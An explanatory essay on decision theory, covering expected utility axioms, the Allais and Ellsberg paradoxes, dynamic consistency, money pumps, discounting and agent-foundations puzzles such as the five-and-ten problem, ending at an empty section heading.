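1. Give the best outcome a utility of 1 and the worst a utility of 0. For any outcome in between, continuity guarantees a probability p at which the agent is indifferent between that outcome and a lottery that gives the best with probability p and the worst otherwise. That p is the outcome's utility.
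2. Independence lets one replace each outcome in a lottery with its equivalent mixture of best and worst, without making the lottery better or worse for the agent.
3. Every lottery now amounts to a single chance of the best outcome, and that chance equals the lottery's expected utility. The agent prefers a larger chance to a smaller one, and transitivity carries this ranking back to the original lotteries.

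The theorem shows only that the agent's preferences are the same as if it calculated expected utilities. It doesn't show that the agent does so, or that a rational agent must satisfy the axioms. The utilities needn't measure how strongly the agent wants each outcome. In an example from *Advice for the Steady* (Thoma 2017), a commuter values cycling in good weather at 4, the subway at 2 and cycling in rain at 1, and thinks that rain is 50% likely. Cycling averages 2.5, but the commuter might still take the subway to be safe. This choice needn't break any axiom. If it doesn't, the theorem would place the subway's utility at least halfway between the other two, whatever the strength of the commuter's desires.

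Von Neumann and Morgenstern took the probabilities as given. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage derived both probabilities and utilities from preferences between acts, where an act assigns an outcome to every possible state of the world. He replaced the independence axiom with the sure-thing principle. If an agent would prefer one act to another given that some event happens, and also given that it doesn't, it should prefer that act when it doesn't know whether the event happens.

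People often violate this principle when they don't know the probabilities. In an example by Daniel Ellsberg, an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather win 100 dollars if a ball drawn from the urn is red than if it is black. But they would also rather win if it is black or yellow than if it is red or yellow. Adding yellow improves both bets by the same amount, so no set of probabilities fits both preferences.

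### Allais's two choices

Suppose 100 lottery tickets are equally likely to win. An agent chooses first between lotteries A and B, then between C and D:

| Lottery | Tickets 1–89 | Tickets 90–99 | Ticket 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| B | $1 million | $5 million | $0 |
| C | $0 | $1 million | $1 million |
| D | $0 | $5 million | $0 |

The most common pattern is to prefer A to B and D to C. A and B pay the same on tickets 1 to 89, as do C and D, so by independence only the other eleven tickets should matter in each choice. On those eleven, A is identical to C, and B is identical to D.

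The conflict also shows up in the utilities. Let the utility of nothing be 0. Preferring A to B then requires

0.11 × U($1 million) > 0.10 × U($5 million),

and preferring D to C requires the opposite.

Savage shared these preferences at first, then decided that they were a mistake. Hammond (2022) recounts in *Prerationality as Avoiding Predictably Regrettable Consequences* that Savage compared himself to a man buying a car for $2,134.56. The man is tempted to add a radio because the total of $2,228.41 seems hardly any higher, but he realises that he would never pay $93.85 for a radio if he already owned the car.

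One defence of the common pattern is that the table leaves out the agent's possible disappointment. Drawing ticket 100 might be more disappointing under B than under D, because the agent has given up a guaranteed million. If the disappointment counts as part of the outcome, the two outcomes differ and the agent may satisfy independence. Thoma replies that we can imagine an agent that wants only money and still has Allais's preferences.

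Here is such an agent. It gives the three prizes utilities of 0, 10 and 11.5, and values a lottery at

10 × w(chance of at least $1 million) + 1.5 × w(chance of $5 million),

where w(p) = p/(2 − p). An expected utility maximiser would use p itself. The weight w(p) is lower than p for every chance short of certainty, so call this agent cautious. It values A at 10 and B at 9.88, but D at 0.605 and C at 0.582. Its preferences are complete, transitive and continuous, and break only independence.

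### Making the second choice in two steps

In 1968, the economist Howard Raiffa showed how the cautious agent would change its mind if the choice were split into two steps. Lotito describes Raiffa's version, which uses an urn with 89 orange balls and 11 white ones, in *Dynamic inconsistency in choice and different models of dynamic choice*.

At 9:00 the agent draws a ball. If it is orange, the agent gets nothing. If it is white, the agent has until 9:05 to choose between a sure million and a gamble that pays five million with probability 10/11. At 8:55 someone asks the agent what it will do if it draws a white ball.

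Planning to take the million gives an 11% chance of a million, which is lottery C. Planning to gamble gives a 10% chance (0.11 × 10/11) of five million, which is lottery D. The cautious agent prefers D, so it plans to gamble. But once it has drawn a white ball, it values the sure million at 10 and the gamble at 9.58, so it takes the million.

The white ball was no surprise, since the plan covered that case. An expected utility maximiser with the same utilities prefers the gamble both before and after the draw. Beforehand, it values the plan to gamble at 1.15 and the other plan at 1.1. After a white ball, it values the gamble at 10.45 and the other option at 10. Drawing the white ball multiplies both values by the same number, so their order doesn't change.

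An agent could have Allais's preferences and still prefer the gamble to a sure million when offered only those two options. That agent keeps its plan in Raiffa's problem, where an orange ball pays nothing, but not in a version where an orange ball pays a million. In that version it plans to take the sure million after a white ball, because this gives lottery A, but it gambles when the time comes. Unless an agent with Allais's preferences is exactly indifferent between the gamble and the sure million at 9:05, it abandons its plan in one of the two versions.

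### Three premises that imply independence

To turn Raiffa's example into an argument for independence, one needs three premises:

- **Time consistency:** The agent carries out the plan that it judged best at the start.
- **Separability:** At any decision point, the agent chooses as it would if the remaining part of the tree were the whole problem.
- **Reduction:** The agent judges a plan only by the probability it gives to each outcome, regardless of the order of draws and choices.

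Suppose an agent satisfies all three and prefers D to C.

1. By reduction, it plans to gamble in the version where an orange ball pays nothing.
2. By time consistency, it gambles when it draws a white ball.
3. By separability, it would also gamble if an orange ball had paid a million, because the options after a white ball are the same.
4. By time consistency again, gambling must have been its plan in that version.
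5. By reduction, it prefers B to A.

The same reasoning works for any pair of lotteries mixed with any third one, which gives independence in general. Someone who keeps Allais's preferences must therefore reject at least one premise. Lotito sets out which premise each kind of agent rejects, and the cautious agent illustrates the differences:

| Way of choosing | Premise given up | Result in Raiffa's problem |
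|---|---|---|
| Naive | Time consistency | Plans to gamble, then takes the million |
| Resolute | Separability | Plans to gamble and does |
| Sophisticated | Reduction | Foresees that it will take the million, and plans on it |

The sophisticated agent violates reduction because it prefers D to C in a single choice but settles for C when it chooses in two steps. It carries out every plan it makes, and in Raiffa's problem it behaves as an expected utility maximiser would.

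In 1988 the economist Peter Hammond proved a more general theorem, covering every finite decision tree with chance events. Grilo (2026), in *Consequentialist Foundations for Expected Utility*, posted a plain-language summary of it by an AI model, which Hammond called very good. The theorem has two main premises:

- **Consequentialism:** If two trees make the same consequences available, the agent's behaviour leads to the same consequences in both.
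- **Consistency:** Behaviour at a decision point stays the same if the rest of the tree is taken as a separate problem.

An agent satisfies these premises in all such trees only if its behaviour fits a complete and transitive ranking that obeys independence and a form of the sure-thing principle. Adding continuity gives expected utility. *Rationality and dynamic consistency under risk and uncertainty* links this result to the three premises above, which follow from applying a single consequentialist hypothesis to parts of trees as well as whole ones.

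The theorem covers only chance events with positive probability. If a decision point had probability zero, the agent's choice there would not change the overall probabilities of the consequences, so consequentialism would make every choice acceptable. By consistency, every choice would also be acceptable when the agent faced that decision on its own, so the agent would have to be indifferent between all outcomes.

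In the comments on Grilo's post, Anthony DiGiovanni objected that the theorem covers an agent's behaviour, not how it should deliberate. Hammond assumes a rule that always marks at least one option as acceptable. If the rule marks two, the theorem treats them as equally good. But an agent that found them impossible to compare and picked one arbitrarily would behave the same way. So the theorem gives a weaker reason to have complete preferences than it first appears to.

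### Machina and McClennen on risks already borne

Economists and philosophers who defend Allais's preferences have mostly rejected separability. The economist Mark Machina did so in 1989, though he called separability "consequentialism", a word Hammond used for a different premise. When the agent draws a white ball, it has already run an 89% risk of getting nothing, and in Machina's view that risk can still affect its preferences.

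In practice, the agent keeps using the original probabilities. After a white ball, the cautious agent would still compare 0.605 for gambling with 0.582 for taking the million, as it did at 8:55, instead of comparing 9.58 with 10. It would gamble as planned and never want to do otherwise.

In Machina's best-known example, a mother has one treat and two children. She would rather toss a coin than give the treat to either child outright. After the toss, the losing child may remind her of this preference and ask her to toss again. The mother can reasonably refuse, because both children have already had their chance.

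The example is persuasive, but one can explain it without giving up independence. The mother cares about fairness, so giving a child the treat after a fair toss is a different outcome from giving it outright. If the outcomes include this difference, she can maximise expected utility. It is harder to say why a risk that did not materialise should matter to an agent that cares only about money.

Edward McClennen, who defended resolute choice in 1990, divided Hammond's argument into separate conditions so that he could accept some and reject others. He too rejected separability. Lotito notes that his theory and Machina's are formally different but substantially equivalent. After a white ball is drawn, Machina's agent prefers to gamble, given the risk it has borne, while McClennen's may prefer the million but still acts on its earlier resolve.

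Both theories show that an agent can violate independence and keep its plans. Hammond and the economist Itzhak Gilboa would disagree about whether it has a reason to. For Hammond, a choice is irrational if it leads to consequences that the agent could have known in advance it would regret. By regret he means only regret over mistakes, such as paying too much for the radio, and not bad luck or feelings of disappointment. Gilboa proposes that a way of choosing is irrational for someone who would want to change it after seeing it analysed. By that test, a person who understands the argument about the urn and still prefers A and D is not irrational.

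Thoma questions whether any one standard supports all the premises. If an agent should satisfy its preferences at each moment between the lotteries then available, the cautious agent should take the million after a white ball, and its earlier plan gives it no reason to gamble. If instead its preferences at the start should determine its choices throughout the problem, it should gamble, but then separability has no support. Unlike someone who gives in to temptation, the agent hasn't changed its preferences, because it would still choose D over C if offered them again.

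She concludes that independence binds only agents that want their ways of choosing to be stable from one situation to the next. Others could keep Allais's preferences and adjust them in the few problems where they cause trouble. This seems right for people, who can make such exceptions. But an agent that applies one formula everywhere can't, so it has to choose between the three premises.

*Dynamic Choice and NonExpected Utility* (Sarin and Wakker, 1998) gives conditions under which an agent that doesn't maximise expected utility can still satisfy both time consistency and separability. This doesn't contradict Hammond's theorem, which requires an agent to meet its conditions in every possible finite decision tree.

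### Money pumps

A money pump makes the cost of violating an axiom concrete. The philosopher Donald Davidson and two colleagues, J. McKinsey and Patrick Suppes, published the original one in 1955 as an argument against cyclic preferences, which violate transitivity. Gustafsson retells it as a story about a new professor with three possible contracts:

- A: a full professorship at $5,000
- B: an associate professorship at $5,500
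- C: an assistant professorship at $6,000

The professor thinks a better title is worth a slightly lower salary, and so prefers A to B and B to C. But the salary difference between A and C is large enough that the professor prefers C to A. The dean starts by offering A, then charges $20 to replace it with C, $20 to replace C with B, and $20 to replace B with A. The professor ends up with the original contract after paying $60.

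The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a case by Warren Quinn in which cyclic preferences do harm without any trader. A person wears a device that delivers an electric current at settings from 0 to 1,000. Each week they can receive $10,000 for turning it up one setting, but they can never turn it back down. They can't feel the difference between neighbouring settings, so each increase seems worth the money. Yet they would much rather be at 0 than at 1,000, where the pain is excruciating.

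A professor who knows the dean's whole scheme can avoid the loss. At the last step they would pay to replace B with A, so accepting B leads back to A with less money. They prefer C to that, so they take the first trade and stop. Gustafsson therefore changes the order of the offers. The professor holds contract A, and the dean announces the following:

1. The professor can pay $20 to keep A and end the negotiation.
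2. If not, the dean will offer B in exchange for A.
3. If the professor refuses that too, the dean will offer C in exchange for A.

At the last offer, the professor would take C. The second offer is therefore a choice between B and C, and they would take B. This makes the first offer a choice between B and A with $20 less. Unless the $20 is enough to change their preference for A over B, they pay it to keep a contract they could have kept for nothing. In this version, the professor loses money because they foresee their later choices.

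Gustafsson uses a similar scheme against agents that violate independence. Suppose the cautious agent holds lottery D, a ticket that gives it the gamble if it draws a white ball. Before the draw, a trader asks for a small fee to make no later offer. If the agent refuses and draws a white ball, the trader will offer it a sure million instead of the gamble. The agent knows it would accept, so refusing to pay the fee leaves it with lottery C. It values D at 0.605 and C at 0.582, so it will pay any fee that lowers the value of its ticket by less than 0.023. Yet it could have kept D for free by refusing both offers.

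The fee is what a sophisticated agent would pay for a binding device, except that here the trader also supplies the temptation. A resolute agent refuses both offers and loses nothing. So the money pump depends on separability, as the argument from Raiffa's example does, and can't persuade someone who rejects separability.

Gustafsson recognises this and defends separability directly. He considers six ways an agent might be resolute and finds a fault in each. If the agent acts against its preferences, it acts irrationally, because those preferences already include everything it cares about. If it changes its preferences to avoid the money pump, it concedes that the old ones were defective. If it cares about sticking to the plan for its own sake, it treats a lost opportunity as a reason to act, which is the same mistake as finishing a bad meal because one has paid for it.

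Gustafsson's argument depends mostly on the last reply, which he acknowledges restricts what a rational agent may care about. The axioms contain no such restriction. His argument is strong against an agent that wants only money but weaker against one that values keeping its resolutions.

A different objection is that if the offers never end, money pumps count against even impeccable preferences. Suppose a trader keeps offering an agent more money, but an agent that accepts every offer must give it all back and pay a penalty. Each offer is worth accepting, so the agent seems bound to lose whatever its preferences are. This resembles the growing reward for which the undiscounted maximiser had no best time to stop. Gustafsson replies that an agent with foresight can't be required to accept every offer, because if it expected to accept all the later ones, it would do better to refuse the first.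 He accepts that the agent may have to give up a sure gain, but thinks this differs from paying for something it could have kept.

### The argument from the long run

An older argument for expected utility relies on repetition. If an agent faces the same gamble many times, the rounds are independent, and its utilities add up, then by the law of large numbers its average utility per round will almost certainly approach the gamble's expected utility. In a long enough series, choosing the option with the higher expected utility almost certainly gives the higher total.

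Paul Samuelson discussed a case of this kind in 1963. He had offered a colleague a coin toss that would win $200 or lose $100. The colleague refused but said he would accept 100 such tosses. The series has an expected gain of $5,000 and about a 1 in 2,300 chance of losing money overall.

Samuelson thought the colleague had made a mistake. If the colleague would refuse a single toss however much he had won or lost so far, then after 99 tosses he would refuse the last one. Knowing this, he would treat the 99th as the last and refuse it too, and so on back to the first toss. So he would accept the series as a whole but refuse to play it one toss at a time, which is much the same conflict as in Raiffa's problem.

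Repetition also makes only the average gain per toss more predictable. Over 100 tosses, its standard deviation falls from $150 to $15, while that of the total gain rises from $150 to $1,500. Someone who cares about the total can't assume that the risks cancel out.

If the stakes grow or shrink with the agent's wealth, the opposite choice can be better in the long run. Suppose each toss raises the agent's wealth by 50% or lowers it by 40%. On average a toss multiplies wealth by 1.05, so after 100 tosses the expected wealth is about 130 times the original. But a typical series has 50 wins and 50 losses, which multiplies wealth by (1.5 × 0.6)^50, or about 0.005. The agent has an 86% chance of ending up poorer. An expected utility maximiser whose utility is the logarithm of its wealth refuses these tosses, while one whose utility is proportional to wealth accepts every one. The long run doesn't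 determine which utility function an agent should have.

Discounting weakens the argument further. An exponential discounter gives most of its weight to the early rounds, so their luck never averages out. For independent gambles, its weighted average is only as predictable as a plain average over

(1 + γ)/(1 − γ)

rounds, even if the series never ends. With γ = 0.9, that is 19 rounds. With γ = 0.99, it is 199. Hyperbolic weights have no such ceiling, but progress is slow, and with k = 1 the first 100 rounds count for about as much as 16 equally weighted ones.

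Nobody expects to face Allais's choice between millions even 19 times, so for large, rare decisions the case for expected utility has to rest on the axioms.

### How discounters fare

An exponential discounter is an expected utility maximiser, so it passes every test based on the axioms. It keeps its plan in Raiffa's problem and in the choice between 100 and 110 dollars, and it has no cyclic preferences for a trader to exploit.

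At any one moment, a hyperbolic discounter satisfies the axioms as well. On day 0, the one with k = 0.25 a day values 100 dollars on day 30 at 11.8 and 110 dollars on day 31 at 12.6, so it prefers to wait. If it has only an 11% chance of getting to make this choice, the values become 1.29 and 1.38, and it still prefers to wait. On day 30 it prefers the 100 dollars, and mixing both options with an 89% chance of nothing doesn't change that. So it satisfies independence on both days, but with a different utility function on each.

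The axioms apply to one set of preferences at a time and don't require today's preferences to match tomorrow's. In the three-premise argument, the naive hyperbolic discounter violates only time consistency. Hammond's consequentialism also rules out this discounter, because a single choice on day 0 leads to 110 dollars on day 31, while a choice on day 30 leads to 100 dollars.

| Naive agent | Axioms at a single moment | Raiffa's problem | 100 or 110 dollars |
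|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential discounter | Satisfies all four | Keeps its plan | Keeps its plan |
| Hyperbolic discounter, k = 0.25 | Satisfies all four | Keeps its plan | Abandons its plan |
| Cautious agent, no discounting | Violates independence | Abandons its plan | Keeps its plan if payment is certain |

The hyperbolic discounter keeps its plan in Raiffa's problem as long as both prizes would arrive on the same date, because it then discounts them equally.

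### From risk to time

The condition in the last row of the table matters because delayed payments are rarely certain. Suppose the cautious agent values each dollar at one unit of utility and thinks a promised payment has a 5% chance of falling through on each day of delay. It doesn't care about delay itself, and it gives a payment after t days a weight of w(0.95^t).

Offered 100 dollars today or 110 tomorrow, the agent values the 110 at 110 × 0.95/1.05 = 99.5 dollars and takes the 100. Offered 100 dollars on day 30 or 110 on day 31, it values them at 12.0 and 12.5 dollars and plans to wait. If the promise still stands on day 30, the 100 dollars are now certain, so the agent takes them and abandons its plan, as the hyperbolic discounter does.

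An expected utility maximiser with the same worries would, in effect, discount exponentially. Each extra day of delay would multiply a reward's value by 0.95, so the maximiser would wait in both cases.

Raiffa's problem has the same structure. The 89% chance of an orange ball reduces the probabilities of both prizes by the same factor, as the 30 days of delay do here. Such a factor doesn't affect an expected utility maximiser's choice, but it can reverse the choice of an agent that gives extra weight to certainty. Machina's reply also applies here. If the cautious agent keeps counting the risk it ran before day 30, it still compares 12.0 with 12.5, and waits. It then keeps its original weights on probabilities as events unfold, as an agent with fixed-date weights does with dates.

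Halevy (2008), in *Strotz Meets Allais*, proposed that people are more impatient about immediate rewards than about distant ones because the present is certain, the future is risky, and people are disproportionately sensitive to certainty. He also reported experimental evidence for this explanation.

The exact mathematical connection took longer to establish. Halevy claimed in *Strotz Meets Allais* that, for a broad class of agents, impatience falls with delay if and only if the agent shows the common ratio effect, a reversal of preference when two probabilities are reduced in the same proportion. In a comment on the paper, Saito showed that one direction of this equivalence fails. He linked extra impatience about the present to the certainty effect, in which one of the two original options is certain, and hyperbolic discounting proper to the common ratio effect.

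A later reply and corrigendum to *Strotz meets Allais* found that part of this was wrong too, because an agent can grow less impatient with delay without showing the certainty effect. Delays of whole days show how an agent treats probabilities such as 0.95, 0.95² and 0.95³, but not how it treats those in between. The link does hold if impatience falls with delay for every unit of time. *The Relation between Behavior under Risk and over Time* (Chakraborty, Halevy and Saito, 2019) then gave full two-way characterisations for agents that regard only present consumption as certain.

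These results don't show that every hyperbolic discounter is really a cautious agent. If both payments were guaranteed, the cautious agent would always wait for the 110 dollars, while an agent that discounts the delay itself would still take the 100.

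## Situations the agent seldom or never meets

The axioms behind expected utility require an agent to rank lotteries that nobody will ever offer it. Ordinary choices also depend on things that never happen. The sophisticated agent, for example, stopped at step 1 because of what it would have done at step 2. An agent therefore needs beliefs about situations it will seldom or never meet, including those that only its own unlikely behaviour could bring about.

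### One action, a million histories

Suppose an agent chooses between two actions at each step and then receives one of two observations. Each step can go four ways, so ten steps can unfold in 4^10 = 1,048,576 ways, of which the agent experiences one. Its policy must specify an action at each of the 349,525 points where the agent might have to choose, though the agent will reach only ten of them.

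Once the agent has settled on a policy, only the observations can vary, so at most 2^10 = 1,024 of the million histories remain possible. In all the others, the agent departs from its policy at some step. It still has to consider those histories when choosing a policy, because other policies lead to them. *Agreeing on Decisions* (2013) notes that backward induction requires agents to define what they would do in situations that never occur. Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, adds that such hypothetical behaviour can matter even when judging a finished journey. If the journey passed close to a dangerous region without entering it, whether the risk was acceptable depends on how the agent would have behaved inside.

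To value its first action, the agent has to know what would happen if it took that action and what it would do next. A naive agent is wrong about what it would do next, so it can misjudge the action even if it knows its environment perfectly.

The first answer also has a problem. In Leonard Savage's example, a cook must decide whether to break a sixth egg, which may be bad, into a bowl with five good ones. Savage's theory defines an act by its outcomes, so breaking a good egg into the bowl yields a six-egg omelette by definition. Shaffer (2009), in *Decision Theory, Intelligent Planning and Counterfactuals*, objects that this takes for granted what the cook needs to know. Only knowledge of how the world works rules out the sixth egg turning the other five to gold. He thinks a rational agent needs a probability for every statement of the form "if I did this and the world were in that state,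 this would result".

It is tempting to equate the probability of "if A, then B" with the conditional probability P(B | A). The philosopher David Lewis showed in 1976 that this can't work in general. Suppose the two were always equal, including after the agent learns something new:

1. If the agent learned that B is true, "if A, then B" would have probability 1.
2. If it learned that B is false, the statement would have probability 0.
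3. Averaging over the two cases, the statement's probability now is P(B) × 1 + P(not B) × 0 = P(B).

So P(B | A) would equal P(B) whatever A and B were, and carrying an umbrella would have no bearing on getting wet. Shaffer considers other ways to assign the probabilities, finds fault with each, and concludes that the foundations of decision theory are doubtful. Lewis's result alone doesn't establish that conclusion. An agent can use P(B | A) in its calculations without treating it as the probability of any statement, as long as A has a nonzero probability.

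### A response that never happens

Sometimes an agent's behaviour depends on how it would respond to something it never does. Suppose an agent can do a chore each day that costs 5 at once and brings 8 the next day. The agent has quasi-hyperbolic weights with β = 0.5 and δ = 0.9. Doing the chore today is worth 0.45 × 8 − 5 = −1.4 to it, so it would rather not. But it wants its later selves to do the chore, because once both the cost and the benefit lie in the future, the benefit is larger. These are its values for four courses of action:

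| Course of action | Value today |
|---|---|
| Do the chore every day from today | 8.5 |
| Skip today, then do it every day | 9.9 |
| Skip today and the next two days, then do it every day | 8.0 |
| Never do it | 0 |

A naive agent plans to start tomorrow, makes the same plan every day and never does the chore. A sophisticated agent can do better by adopting a policy of doing the chore every day but never doing it again after a single missed day. Under this policy, missing today is worth 0 and doing the chore is worth 8.5, so every self does it. The agent would also stop after a missed day, because doing the chore once is worth −1.4 if none of its later selves will do it.

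The policy is therefore subgame-perfect, and someone who watched the agent for years would only ever see it do the chore. Never doing the chore is also subgame-perfect. The diligent agent differs from the idle one in what it expects to follow a missed day, a situation it never meets.

The threat is fragile, however, because after a missed day the agent could gain by forgetting about it and starting again, which is worth 8.5 instead of 0. The possibility of such reconsideration led Asheim to ask for more than subgame-perfectness. A milder response is more credible. If a missed day leads to two more days off and then a return to work, missing today is worth 8.0, still less than the 8.5 from working. On the first of those days off, the agent values finishing the break at 8.9 and going back to work immediately at 8.5, so it has no reason to cut the break short that day.

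An exponential discounter with γ = 0.9 will do today's chore without any threat, because the chore is worth 0.9 × 8 − 5 = 2.2 to it whatever happens later.

In games between separate players, a threat can support behaviour even if nobody would carry it out. Subgame perfection rules out such threats. *Acyclicity of Preferences, Nash Equilibria, and Subgame Perfect Equilibria* (2007) gives a small game tree with a Nash equilibrium (where no player could gain by changing strategy alone) whose payoffs backward induction never produces.

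Ruling out situations that an agent seldom or never meets can be costly when other people can predict the agent. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) describes a researcher who can predict an artificial agent's choices from its source code. The researcher could release a computer virus that will cost them both at least 150 million dollars unless the agent pays 100 million to stop it, but will do so only if quite sure that the agent would pay. Once the virus is out, paying is cheaper than refusing, so an agent that judges each choice by its effects from then on would pay, and therefore receives the demand. If the researcher predicts correctly, an agent that would refuse never receives it. Refusing is the better policy even if the researcher is often wrong. If half of all refusers were attacked by mistake and each lost 150 million, refusers would lose 75 million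 on average, against 100 million for those who pay.

How an agent would respond to a situation can also matter when that situation could have arisen but didn't. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes a card game in which Alice draws a high or a low card and may show it to Bob, who then states his probability p that it is high. Alice loses p² dollars. If she draws a low card, she loses nothing by showing it. But if she always showed low cards, Bob would know that a hidden card was high, and she would lose a dollar whenever she drew one. She loses 50 cents a game on average if she always shows low cards, and 25 cents if she never shows a card.

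Under Wei Dai's updateless decision theory, Alice should do whatever her earlier self would have committed to, so she keeps the low card hidden. This is close to Greene's rule for the stranded traveller. Demski and Garrabrant point out that Dai's rule makes sense only if the earlier self could foresee every possible situation, which no agent much smaller than its environment can do.

### Conditioning on an event of probability zero

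The sophisticated agent knows that it will stop at step 1. It is hard to say what its second self should believe if the agent reached step 2 anyway. One of the assumptions behind the prediction would have to be wrong, perhaps the assumption that the agent chooses sensibly.

Game theorists call this the backward induction paradox. The economist Robert Aumann proved that in a natural class of games, play follows backward induction if the players are rational, know that they all are, know that they know it, and so on. *A tutorial for computer scientists on finite extensive games with perfect information* (2022) sets out the result. But *Perfect Prediction Equilibrium* (2014) describes the objection that the argument assumes rationality at points in the game that rational players never reach. For example, in a game where two players take turns to claim a growing pot of money or leave it for the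 other, backward induction has the first player claim it immediately. To work this out, the first player has to imagine how the second would react to finding the pot unclaimed. But the second would then have seen the first do something that, by assumption, a rational player doesn't do. In 1992 Philip Reny showed that in such a game the assumption is contradictory everywhere off the predicted path.

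The mathematics breaks down at the same place. The conditional probability of B given A is

P(B | A) = P(A and B)/P(A),

and if A has probability zero, this is 0/0. For events outside the agent's control, the gap often does little harm, since an outcome with probability zero adds nothing to an expected utility. For the agent's own actions it is more serious. An agent that is certain to choose one action gives the others probability zero, yet needs their expected utilities to know that it has chosen the best.

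### The five-and-ten problem

Agent foundations, a branch of AI safety research, studies what it means for an agent to reason well when it is part of the world it reasons about. In the five-and-ten problem, one of the field's standard puzzles, an agent that cares only about money can take a 5-dollar bill or a 10-dollar bill. It should take the 10, but Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that takes the 5 because of a valid proof.

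The agent knows its own source code and that of its environment. It spends a long time looking for a proof of a statement of the form "if I take the 5, I get x, and if I take the 10, I get y". If it finds one in which x is larger than y, it takes the 5. Otherwise it takes the 10. Let S be the statement "if I take the 5, I get 5, and if I take the 10, I get 0".

1. Suppose S has a proof. The agent finds it and takes the 5.
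2. The agent then gets 5, so the first half of S is true. It doesn't take the 10, and in ordinary logic an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true, so the second half is true as well.
3. The agent's own proof system can carry out steps 1 and 2. It can therefore prove that if S has a proof, S is true.
4. By a theorem of the logician Martin Löb, whenever a system can prove this about a statement, it can also prove the statement itself. So S has a proof, and the agent takes the 5.

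More thinking doesn't help the agent, because each step of its reasoning is correct. Experience doesn't help either, because the agent never takes the 10 and so never sees what would happen if it did. Discounting makes no difference, because both bills are available at once.

Demski and Garrabrant admit that this agent's design is slightly rigged, since it takes one action if it finds a proof and the other if it doesn't. A more even-handed agent could accept any proof about both actions, starting with the shortest, and take the action that the proof shows to be better. In this simple environment, it would take the 10. But if the environment behaves the same way and is only harder to predict, the shortest proof may again be misleading.

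The case is useful even if no real machine ever passes up money for this reason. Everything in it is known and the right answer is obvious, so it gives a clean test for theories of what would happen if the agent did something else.

### Back-up beliefs

One remedy is to stop defining conditional probability as a ratio. Halpern (2018), in *Lexicographic probability, conditional probability, and nonstandard probability*, traces this approach to Karl Popper and Bruno de Finetti in the 1930s. They took conditional probabilities as basic, so P(B | A) can have a value even if A has probability zero. The values still have to fit together. If G is part of F and F is part of E, then

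P(G | E) = P(G | F) × P(F | E).

*Ordered Surprises and Conditional Probability Systems* (Dominiak, Kovach and Tserenjigmid, 2022) proves that, if there are finitely many possibilities, an agent satisfies this rule exactly when it has an ordered list of beliefs and uses the first one that its evidence doesn't rule out. In the paper's coin-toss example, the agent's first belief gives heads and tails a probability of 1/2 each. Its second is that the coin has landed on an edge, with probability 7/8 for the normal edge and 1/8 for a worn one. Its third is that the coin has landed on one of two marked spots. If the agent learns that the coin is either on the worn edge or on a marked spot, it drops the first belief, adopts the second and concludes that the coin is on the worn edge.

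The economist Pietro Ortoleva proposed another rule, under which a surprised agent should multiply each belief's initial weight by the probability it gave the evidence, and adopt the belief with the highest score. If the three beliefs start with weights of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, the second scores 1/3 × 1/8 = 1/24 and the third 1/6 × 1 = 1/6, so the agent now concludes that the coin is on a marked spot. Its conditional probabilities no longer obey the product rule, although its reasoning seems sensible enough.

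Halpern also compares approaches that give an unexpected event an infinitely small probability instead of zero. The event can then break a tie between two options but can't outweigh any ordinary difference between them.

In the five-and-ten problem, these methods remove the division by zero but still allow the absurd belief. An agent that is certain to take the 5 can hold the back-up belief that taking the 10 would bring nothing. This belief is just as consistent with the product rule as the belief that taking the 10 would bring 10 dollars.

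### Supposing a different action

Another remedy is to ask what the action would cause, without asking how likely the agent is to take it. Soares and Fallenstein describe the usual method, developed by the computer scientist Judea Pearl. One draws a graph with an arrow from each cause to its effects. To evaluate an action, one cuts the arrows that lead into it, sets the action directly and traces its consequences. Setting the action to "take the 10" gives 10 dollars, however unlikely the agent was to take it.

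An agent that conditions on its own choice and one that intervenes can choose differently even when every probability is positive. In another of their cases, an agent thinks there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. A researcher who knows whether there is a scandal, and can predict the agent, sends it a request for $100 million only if there is no scandal and the agent would pay, or if there is a scandal and the agent would refuse. The request explains all this. An agent that conditions on its choice pays, because paying is evidence that there is no scandal. An agent that intervenes refuses, because paying can't prevent a scandal. Over all cases, the agent that pays loses about $100.2 million on average, and the one that refuses loses $0.6 million.

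But someone has to supply the graph. In a detailed model of the world, the agent's action is the activity of many transistors rather than a single point, and calculating has side effects. If the agent might overheat, for example, thinking hard about an action could change its result. The method also holds fixed everything the action doesn't cause. Suppose two identical programs each choose whether to cooperate. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if neither does. If only one cooperates, it gets 0 and the other gets 3. With the other program's choice held fixed, refusing always brings 1 more, so both refuse and get 1. Soares and Fallenstein think they should cooperate, because identical programs can't choose differently, but many decision theorists accept the refusal.

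In the five-and-ten problem, cutting the arrows gives the right answer because an outsider has already separated the agent from its environment. Demski and Garrabrant argue that the agent can't simply do the same from inside, because it never observes how its payoff depends on actions it doesn't take.

### Small errors and deliberate exploration

A third remedy gives every action some chance of happening. David Kreps and Robert Wilson used this idea in game theory to define a sequential equilibrium. They gave every move a positive probability, calculated the players' beliefs in the ordinary way and then let the probabilities of the unlikely moves shrink towards zero. Dominiak and colleagues note that this leads to the same beliefs as an ordered list. If the coin has a probability of about 0.001 of landing on an edge and about 0.001² of landing on a marked spot, an agent that learns it is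 on the worn edge or a marked spot gives the worn edge a probability of about 99%. As these small probabilities shrink, that figure approaches 100%.

Errors make the probabilities well defined, but these may not be the probabilities the agent needs. The MIRI papers *Embedded Agency* and *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* both discuss an agent that takes its best action only if a cosmic ray damages its circuits. If it has taken that action, it is probably damaged and might even pay to have itself reset, so the action looks bad and the agent avoids it. The probability is correct as evidence about what caused the action, but it is little guide to what the action would have led to in an undamaged agent.

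An agent can instead make errors on purpose. Under epsilon-exploration, it takes a random action with a small probability ε and learns from the result. If the agent in the five-and-ten problem takes the other bill in one round out of a hundred, it will discover after about a hundred rounds that the 10-dollar bill is worth 10 dollars. If it keeps exploring at that rate, it then loses an average of 5 cents a round.

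Random exploration is the most practical of the remedies, but it requires many similar rounds. The agent must also be unable to predict when it will explore, or it may treat those rounds as a separate case and learn nothing about the others. Even then, a random act can have different consequences from the same act done as a policy. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an applicant for a job as a security guard, whose interviewer can read the applicant's source code. A single random theft might go unpunished, but the interviewer would see a policy of stealing in the code and wouldn't hire the applicant.

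### Rare losses at a distance

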